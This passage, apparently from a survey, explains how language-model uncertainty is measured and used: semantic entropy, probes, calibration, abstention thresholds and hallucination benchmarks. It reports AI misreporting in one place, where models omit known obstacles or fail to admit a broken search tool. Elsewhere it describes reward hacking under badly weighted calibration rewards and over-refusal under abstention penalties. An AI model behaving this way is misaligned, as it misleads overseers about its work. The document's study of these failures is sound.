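Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models judge their own answers. They followed up by asking the model whether a proposed answer was true or false. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true", so it also requires token probabilities. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt also contained other answers the model had given to the question and up to 20 solved examples for it to learn from.

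Users can also ask a chatbot how confident it is, either as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This requires no special access to the model, but the reply is also generated text. Haiku's account of its arithmetic did not always match its computation, and a stated confidence of 90% may likewise not reflect how the model produced its answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with the problem of wording, and the 2024 paper developed it further. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with the usual random choice of words. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

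$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would give $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the maximum for three answers. The method suits errors of this kind, where the model has no fact to draw on and its answer depends on chance. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly and sometimes named a similar mutation.

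Semantic entropy can miss a popular falsehood, because a model may repeat it every time it is asked. If a model answers ten times that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for ten correct answers about Paris, and asking a hundred times would not help. A chatbot that finds the same Pravda article on every search could also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect errors a model has learned from bad data, or systematic failures of reasoning.

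They computed $p_c$ in two ways. One adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, and the other counts the answers, as in the example above. Counting worked about as well, and it works on closed models because it needs only the text they generate.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported that the model was uncertain. Later versions measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, also adjust for unstable token probabilities. They report consistently better results than rival methods in 116 experiments, but only on models with 13 billion weights or fewer.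 If a model gives the same false answer ten times, these methods still don't flag it as uncertain.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. To train one, researchers collect a few hundred of the model's answers, record the model's activity for each, mark the answers as right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the marks. This requires access to the model's weights and a set of marked answers, but researchers don't have to sample the model repeatedly. The main risk is that the probe learns something specific to the training questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on one set of questions did worse on others.

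Probes might catch some errors that semantic entropy misses. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that a model computes its token probabilities from its internal activity, and that those probabilities determine how its answers spread over different meanings. Information lost at one step cannot be recovered at a later one. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time, so its semantic entropy was low, but its internal activity was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. The example shows only that this can happen. If a model has learned a myth the same way it learned true facts, its internal activity may not indicate uncertainty either.

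When Liang and colleagues asked a model for an opinion, it varied the wording of its answers but always took the same side. An uncertainty score based on wording would have indicated doubt, while one based on meaning would not.

### Results in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They used five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions from real Google searches, and simple mathematics problems. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

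| Score | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers and their token probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten answers, token probabilities and solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of exact wordings | Ten answers and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Probe | Internal activity and marked answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy clearly outperformed the alternatives, but it still ranked about a fifth of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. P(True) got better as the models got larger, so its disadvantage might be smaller today.

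For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again gave better rankings than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Semantic entropy can detect only arbitrary errors, yet it outperformed a probe that could in principle detect other kinds. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the mistakes, which seems right for these questions. But they withheld the reference passages that came with some of the question sets, partly to provoke confabulation, so the result does not show how common arbitrary errors are when a chatbot is given a web page to draw on.

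### How the ranking changes with the task

Two years later, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four tasks:

- answering short factual questions from memory
- writing longer answers from memory
- refusing questions about things that do not exist
- staying faithful to a supplied document

Most uncertainty scores did moderately well or better on the short questions, and the best relied on token probabilities. As a group, the scores were much closer to chance on faithfulness to a document. This is a serious weakness, because chatbots with web search are used largely to summarise documents. The two tasks also define an error differently. In the document task, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the document does not support it, and a model may show no uncertainty about a fact it learned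 in training.

The researchers then ranked the scores for each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For the same model on different tasks, $\tau$ averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. This means that any two scores ranked in the same order on both tasks only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the model mattered less. On the same task, $\tau$ between models was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only about 0.3 for the other two tasks. So a score that worked well on trivia may not work well for checking summaries, even with the same model.

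For document-based answers from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, answer length predicted hallucinations better than any of the uncertainty scores. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Longer answers contain more claims, any of which could be false. Among answers of similar length, the token count was almost useless. The probability of the whole answer still separated good answers from bad ones for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but did no better than chance for Llama 2. A comparison that doesn't control for length may therefore overstate how well a score detects hallucinations, because the score may partly be detecting long answers.

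Agnimo and colleagues used three models from 2023 because people had marked hallucinations in those models' answers for the document task. Their numbers may not carry over to newer models. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families on trivia, school mathematics and programming. They also found that results depended on the task. But of the 21 methods they tried, the best two overall measure how far sampled answers agree and don't need token probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues found that scores based on contradictions between samples did well on questions answered from memory and less well on documents and refusals. Ou and colleagues didn't test documents or refusals, which probably explains part of the difference.

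Ou and colleagues also found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores. Larger models usually know more, so some of their lower uncertainty must be justified, but we cannot tell from the scores alone how much is overconfidence.

### Long answers and invented people

A single uncertainty score for a whole answer can hide false claims within it. A model writing a biography with 30 claims may be certain of most of the words, including grammar and stock phrases, while guessing the dates. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, tested an extreme case by asking four models for biographies of people who do not exist. They made most of the names by recombining or misspelling real ones, as in "Albert Einstan". The models sometimes wrote the biography, and existing uncertainty scores could stay low even when the text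 contained many false claims.

Zhang and colleagues split each answer into facts, scored the facts separately and then combined the scores. This raised the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.2 over the best competing method. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 77 questions and the researchers created both the questions and the method. They also wanted the score to be high when a model wrote a biography and low when it refused. A system that only recognised refusals would do well by that standard, even if it could not find a false date in a real person's biography.

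### Combining scores

If the best score depends on the task, a developer can use several and learn from examples how much weight to give each. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They computed a range of confidence scores for each answer, including semantic entropy, P(True), stated confidence and token probabilities, and trained several kinds of classifier to combine them. The simplest reliable one was logistic regression, which turns scores $s_1$ to $s_K$ into a single confidence

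$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_K s_K)}}$$

The training sets the weights $w_1$ to $w_K$ and the constant $b$, using answers already marked as right or wrong.

The best combination of scores beat the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of model and question set. The gains were mostly modest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88, and for GPT-4o on difficult factual questions it rose from 0.84 to 0.87. As few as 100 marked answers produced some of the improvement. The comparison was stricter than necessary because the researchers picked the best single score using the test results, which a developer could not do.

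Combining scores that need only the model's text worked nearly as well as combining all the scores. Combining scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer helped little, and those probabilities sometimes carried almost no information. On the difficult factual questions, the best score based on these probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the best score based on text alone. At least for these models, people who can't see the token probabilities lose little.

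A combination of scores trained on one set of questions usually worked on a similar set, beating the best single score in 23 of 28 tests. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the set being tested. But these tests covered only similar tasks, such as two sets of mathematics problems. Rankings agreed little across tasks in Agnimo and colleagues' study, so a combination trained on trivia could easily fail on summaries. Long answers also remained difficult. On claims about the world's largest rivers, the best combination for GPT-4o reached an AUROC of only 0.71.

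### Measuring calibration

All these comparisons use the AUROC, which measures only the ranking of the answers. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the differences, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

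$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.1.

Two scores with an ECE of zero can differ greatly in how well they pick out errors. The table shows two invented scores for the same 200 answers, of which 160 are right. Each score divides the answers into two groups of 100.

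| | Less confident group | More confident group | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 75% confidence, 75 right | 85% confidence, 85 right | 0 | 0.58 |
| Score B | 60% confidence, 60 right | 100% confidence, 100 right | 0 | 0.81 |

With score B, all 40 errors fall in one group, while with score A, 15 of them are among the answers rated more highly. The ECE cannot distinguish the two scores because it measures only whether each percentage is accurate on average. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It does distinguish them, at about 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B.

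Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If answers scored at 90% are right only 70% of the time, a developer who has some answers marked right or wrong can relabel the 90% as 70%. This relabelling can't turn score A into score B, because it doesn't change the ranking. Chauhan and colleagues found that single scores were often badly calibrated despite reasonable AUROCs, but their trained combinations of scores had an ECE no higher than 0.06 in any setting.

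### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated without anyone trying to make them so. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its most likely answer on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text. If that change is easy to learn, pre-training should already have made it. The change is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume, plausibly, that pre-training finds the easy ones.

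They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference tuning was not.

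Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, it will be right in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of cases. If it always gives A, it will be right in 60%. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours always giving A. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that such training can concentrate a model's probability on single outputs. If a model always gave A, ten samples would agree and the semantic entropy would be 0, even though 40% of such answers are wrong. The effect is not always so complete in practice, since Farquhar and colleagues got their 0.79 from post-trained models.

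Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a good share of their sampled answers disagreed with it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in six models using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It computed the expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four answer options.

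| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration remained when the researchers removed the chat format and prompted the post-trained models like base models, so the format caused only a small part of it.

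The researchers showed the models a question and an answer, attributed either to the model or to the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident in answers attributed to themselves, on average by 16 percentage points when measured by P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal scales. The answers were identical in both conditions, and in many cases the model would not have chosen them. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

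This finding seems to conflict with the evidence that models tend to agree with users. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists both tendencies among the ways post-training distorts confidence. They may occur in different situations, since a user who asks a model to check an answer has not necessarily said they believe it.

### Training models to be calibrated

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* argues that the damage will continue as long as developers measure accuracy but not calibration. Several studies from 2026 suggest that developers can repair much of it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to restore the calibration of a small Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning on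 the solutions supplied with the problems cut it to 83.1%.

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. The model gives an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $q = p$, and its average reward is then $p^2$. It therefore gains both by being right more often and by being honest about its doubts.

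The two parts of the reward must be weighted carefully. If the penalty counted three times as much, the average reward for an honest attempt would be $p - 3p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below two thirds. On such questions, the model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of failure in experiments, where badly designed rewards reduced accuracy, mainly on the harder questions.

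Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration inevitably conflict when a single objective covers both. They train the two separately and report that this keeps the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with much less overconfidence. A reasoning model may also state nearly the same high confidence for everything, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains the model to use a wider range of confidence values, and reports better calibration and rankings on 16 benchmarks.

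These fixes come from research on open models and standard tests, and none of the studies shows how reliable the confidence figures are on unfamiliar subjects. The fixes also depend on answers that someone can check, which is easy for mathematics and harder for a news story that broke this morning.

### Doubt and toxicity

None of these scores measures toxicity. A score based on token probabilities would rate the swearword that GPT-2 favoured before its preference tuning as the most certain choice. P(True) is no better suited, because an insult is usually not a claim that could be true or false.

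Semantic entropy doesn't help detect toxicity either. A model that follows a hostile instruction might write ten versions of one insult, with an entropy of 0, or ten different insults, with an entropy of 2.30, though both sets are equally abusive. Ten friendly poems about ten different things would also score 2.30. The studies by Farquhar, Agnimo, Ou and Chauhan and their colleagues tested facts, mathematics, code and faithfulness to documents, but not abuse. The argument against using these scores for toxicity is therefore based on what they measure, not on experimental evidence.

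The technique behind probes also works for toxicity if the labels are changed, as in the classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on toxic comments. But such a classifier detects abuse whether or not the model is uncertain.

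## Using uncertainty to withhold or qualify answers

Once a developer has a confidence score for each answer, the simplest way to decide which answers to show is to pick a threshold and replace any answer that scores below it with "I don't know". Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. It should be higher for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer could kill someone, than for pub quiz questions, where it would do little harm.

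### When an answer is worth giving

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose writing this comparison into the tests that developers use. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the instructions state openly. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average score for giving it is

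$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. So a model that wants points should answer when its confidence exceeds $t$ and abstain otherwise.

At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points.

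If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering should be $k/(k+1)$.

This gives a way to judge NewsGuard's finding that chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier. If each debunked claim earns a point and each repeated one loses $k$ points, the scores are $51 - 18k$ for 2024 and $65 - 35k$ for 2025. The 2024 score is higher when $k$ is above about 0.82, so anyone who thinks repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as debunking one does good should prefer the 2024 results.

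The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If an overconfident model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, they all pass a threshold of 0.75, and the model loses an average of 0.2 points on each. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the number of right answers withheld also depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Scores A and B in the previous section's table are both perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.8, the model withholds all 40 errors and 60 right answers with score B, while with score A it withholds 75 right answers and still lets 15 errors through.

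### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, which is equivalent to setting $t$ to 0. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

A hypothetical model takes a 100-question test. It assigns 95% confidence to each of 60 answers and 30% to each of the other 40, and its confidence matches how often it is right.

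| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69% | −24 |
| Withholds the doubtful 40 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | 48 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the version that makes ten times as many errors wins by 12 points.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. These nine include GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

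Some newer tests penalise errors more heavily without removing the incentive to guess. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A model therefore has good reason to leave out a doubtful citation it doesn't need. But a submission must also meet every requirement to pass, so a model that leaves a required point blank presumably fails too and loses nothing by guessing.

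Kalai and colleagues want to change the established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test won't help much if models that express uncertainty rank lower on all the others. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that answers readily does best when the penalty is low and a cautious one does best when it is high, so developers can reasonably object to either penalty. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to whatever threshold is set. Researchers could then run the same test at several thresholds and check, for instance, that at least 90% of the answers a model gives at a threshold of 0.9 are correct.

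Mathematically, accuracy scoring never favours abstaining, but this doesn't establish that it is the main reason chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues did not test that by training the same model under both scoring rules. Developers also train models on people's preferences, and people may prefer definite answers. If so, training would still favour definite answers over "I don't know", even if every benchmark changed.

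### Dropping the doubtful claims

Withholding a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence in it is doubtful. A model could instead answer less specifically, giving a birthday as "sometime in autumn" when it isn't sure of the date. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned this idea into a procedure with a guaranteed error rate. The procedure treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't need the weights or token probabilities.

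GPT-4 writes an answer and then splits it into separate claims. Each claim gets a score. In the version that worked best, the software samples five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim, using GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The software deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest together.

To choose the threshold, the researchers need a calibration set, a collection of questions where people have marked each claim in the model's answer as right or wrong. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claims, at that threshold or any higher one. If there are 99 calibration questions and the developer wants 80% of the trimmed answers to be free of error, the developer sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 80th.

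This works because a new question also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 80th is therefore 80 in 100. In general, with $n$ calibration questions and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the developer uses the threshold in position

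$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The trimmed answer is then entirely right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves with Google because they had found extensive errors in earlier marking by crowd workers.

| Task | Gain in fully correct answers | Claims removed |
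|---|---|---|
| Biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| Questions from Google searches | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 15 points | about a tenth |

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy that said he was born in Toronto on July 30, 1942, and had been nominated three times for the Governor General's Award. The trimmed version left out both claims but still mentioned his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. It is still useful, but not to a reader who wants to know his age.

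The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but it is then worthless in practice. If a model repeats a popular myth in all five extra answers, the myth gets the highest possible score, and any threshold that removes it also removes everything else in the answer. If the calibration set has enough answers like this, the procedure will meet its target by returning nothing.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A model can meet an 80% target while being right 95% of the time about celebrities and 50% of the time about local councillors, if enough of the questions are about celebrities. When the threshold was fitted on only 25 questions, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits of the data. The guarantee also fails if new questions differ from the calibration set, so a developer who calibrates on biographies cannot guarantee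 accuracy on new rumours, the area where NewsGuard and AFP found that chatbots performed worst.

Deleting claims can also mislead. In the ISD's tests of voting questions, omissions were already more common in the English answers than outdated or inaccurate statements. A procedure that only deletes claims will reduce the errors but add omissions.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can set a threshold in the surrounding software without changing the model, or they can train the model itself to abstain. The simplest way to train it is to change the reward in reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which teaches the model to guess because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. This cut hallucinations by more than a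 quarter compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, across four sets of factual questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule under which a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model trained with this penalty learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is reasonable for trivia but too risky for medicine. Training builds the threshold into the model's weights, so a hospital that wants a threshold of 0.95 cannot easily change it.

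Basing the reward partly on the model's stated confidence avoids that problem, because each user can apply a different threshold to it. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the calibration reward from the previous section, which subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Their models became much better calibrated without losing accuracy, and the improvement carried over to kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

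Both kinds of training can make a model refuse too often. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, but its confidence is no higher for those than for the wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it scores $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points per answer on average, so it does best by refusing every question, which scores 0. A penalty can teach a model to be selective only if the model can rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, and even then it will withhold some right answers. By abstaining, the invented model in the table above avoided 28 errors but also withheld 12 right answers.

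### What a "hallucination rate" measures

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*, an Arabic news article, these figures came from internal tests, and OpenAI temporarily changed the 4.2% to 2.0%. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's table, put the two models' rates at 51% and 92%.

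Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, got its figures from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part, out of all the questions it didn't get right. A model that knew 95% of the answers and guessed wrong on the others would have a rate of 100%, although it was wrong on only one question in 20. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but doesn't by itself show how often that happens.

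Artificial Analysis reports that accuracy rose by four points while the hallucination rate fell. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 54%. The rates would then give these results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 23 | 23 |

On these assumptions, errors halved and non-answers rose nearly sixfold. Because accuracy did not fall, the extra non-answers seem to have replaced mostly wrong answers. Good abstention should do this, and OpenAI achieved it while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for "I don't know". When GPT-6 Astra didn't get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of abstaining, so it still guesses often.

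OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, which uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures what share of the new model's responses contain any error and how often the model repeats the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. If the 4.2% comes from this test, it overstates how often ChatGPT's users meet an error. But testing on mistakes by a developer's older models also favors its new model, because a new model with different weaknesses would avoid many of them.

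In older figures for GPT-5.2, the error rate depends heavily on whether claims or whole responses are counted. Aigazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI's card for the model put incorrect claims at 0.8% and responses with at least one major error at 5.8%, both on prompts meant to resemble ordinary conversations. If errors were independent, responses with seven or eight claims each would produce roughly that gap.

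The company Vectara gives models short documents to summarise and measures the share of summaries that add information not in the document, even if that information is true. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* lists rates from the summer of 2025 ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 4.9% for GPT-5 mini. Vectara's 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 is not comparable with OpenAI's 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, because the two companies measure different things.

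Honesty about unfinished work is closely related to abstention. Users don't benefit from a model knowing its limits if it doesn't report them. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was broken, and checked whether they admitted this in their final message. Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. The improvement may not last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from their system card that both are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

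### Withholding abusive text

The threshold rule also applies to toxicity, but the probability has to come from a toxicity classifier instead of the model's doubt about its answer. If showing an abusive text does $k$ times as much harm as withholding a harmless one, the software should block a text when its probability of being abusive exceeds $1/(k+1)$. For $k = 9$, the threshold is 10%.

Calibration matters at least as much for toxicity scores. In a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, software that treated a Perspective score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of toxicity could delete about 20 harmless comments for each toxic one. If the score is also too high for African American English, most of the wrongly deleted comments will come from people who write in it.

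Developers face the same trade-off when they train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled such requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. However, on requests that combined text with images, Astra did slightly worse than Sol in the hate category, though the difference could be due to chance. The tests used difficult conversations, so they do not measure how often the models make such errors in ordinary use.

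### What readers do with stated doubt

Many answers are worth giving but too uncertain to state without qualification. A system can attach a confidence estimate to them, which helps only if readers take it into account.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Participants read the models' answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short factual questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When they read the explanations the models normally gave, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not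 convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, so more explanation may not lead to better-informed trust. Automated grading has a similar weakness. OpenAI notes that its health benchmarks can reward longer responses that aren't really better. It deducts points for length to compensate, but readers have no such correction.

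When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. The models in the study are now out of date, but the result is mostly about how readers respond to wording, which has changed less. The benefit depends on the model's confidence being reliable, since a reader who trusts an overconfident model's "I am sure" will be worse off than one who ignores it.

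How a model words its uncertainty also matters. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

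## Checking answers for consistency

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the same question in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. Consistency checks automate this. They assume that a model's answers stay the same when it has learned a fact and vary when it has not. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy also uses repeated sampling and makes the same assumption. Repeated sampling cannot catch a falsehood that the model produces every time, such as a popular myth.

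Variation can also be harmless. A model asked to name a river in France can give five different answers that are all correct.

### Voting over sampled reasoning

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If 18 solutions end in 72, 9 end in 64 and the other 13 give various other answers, the method returns 72.

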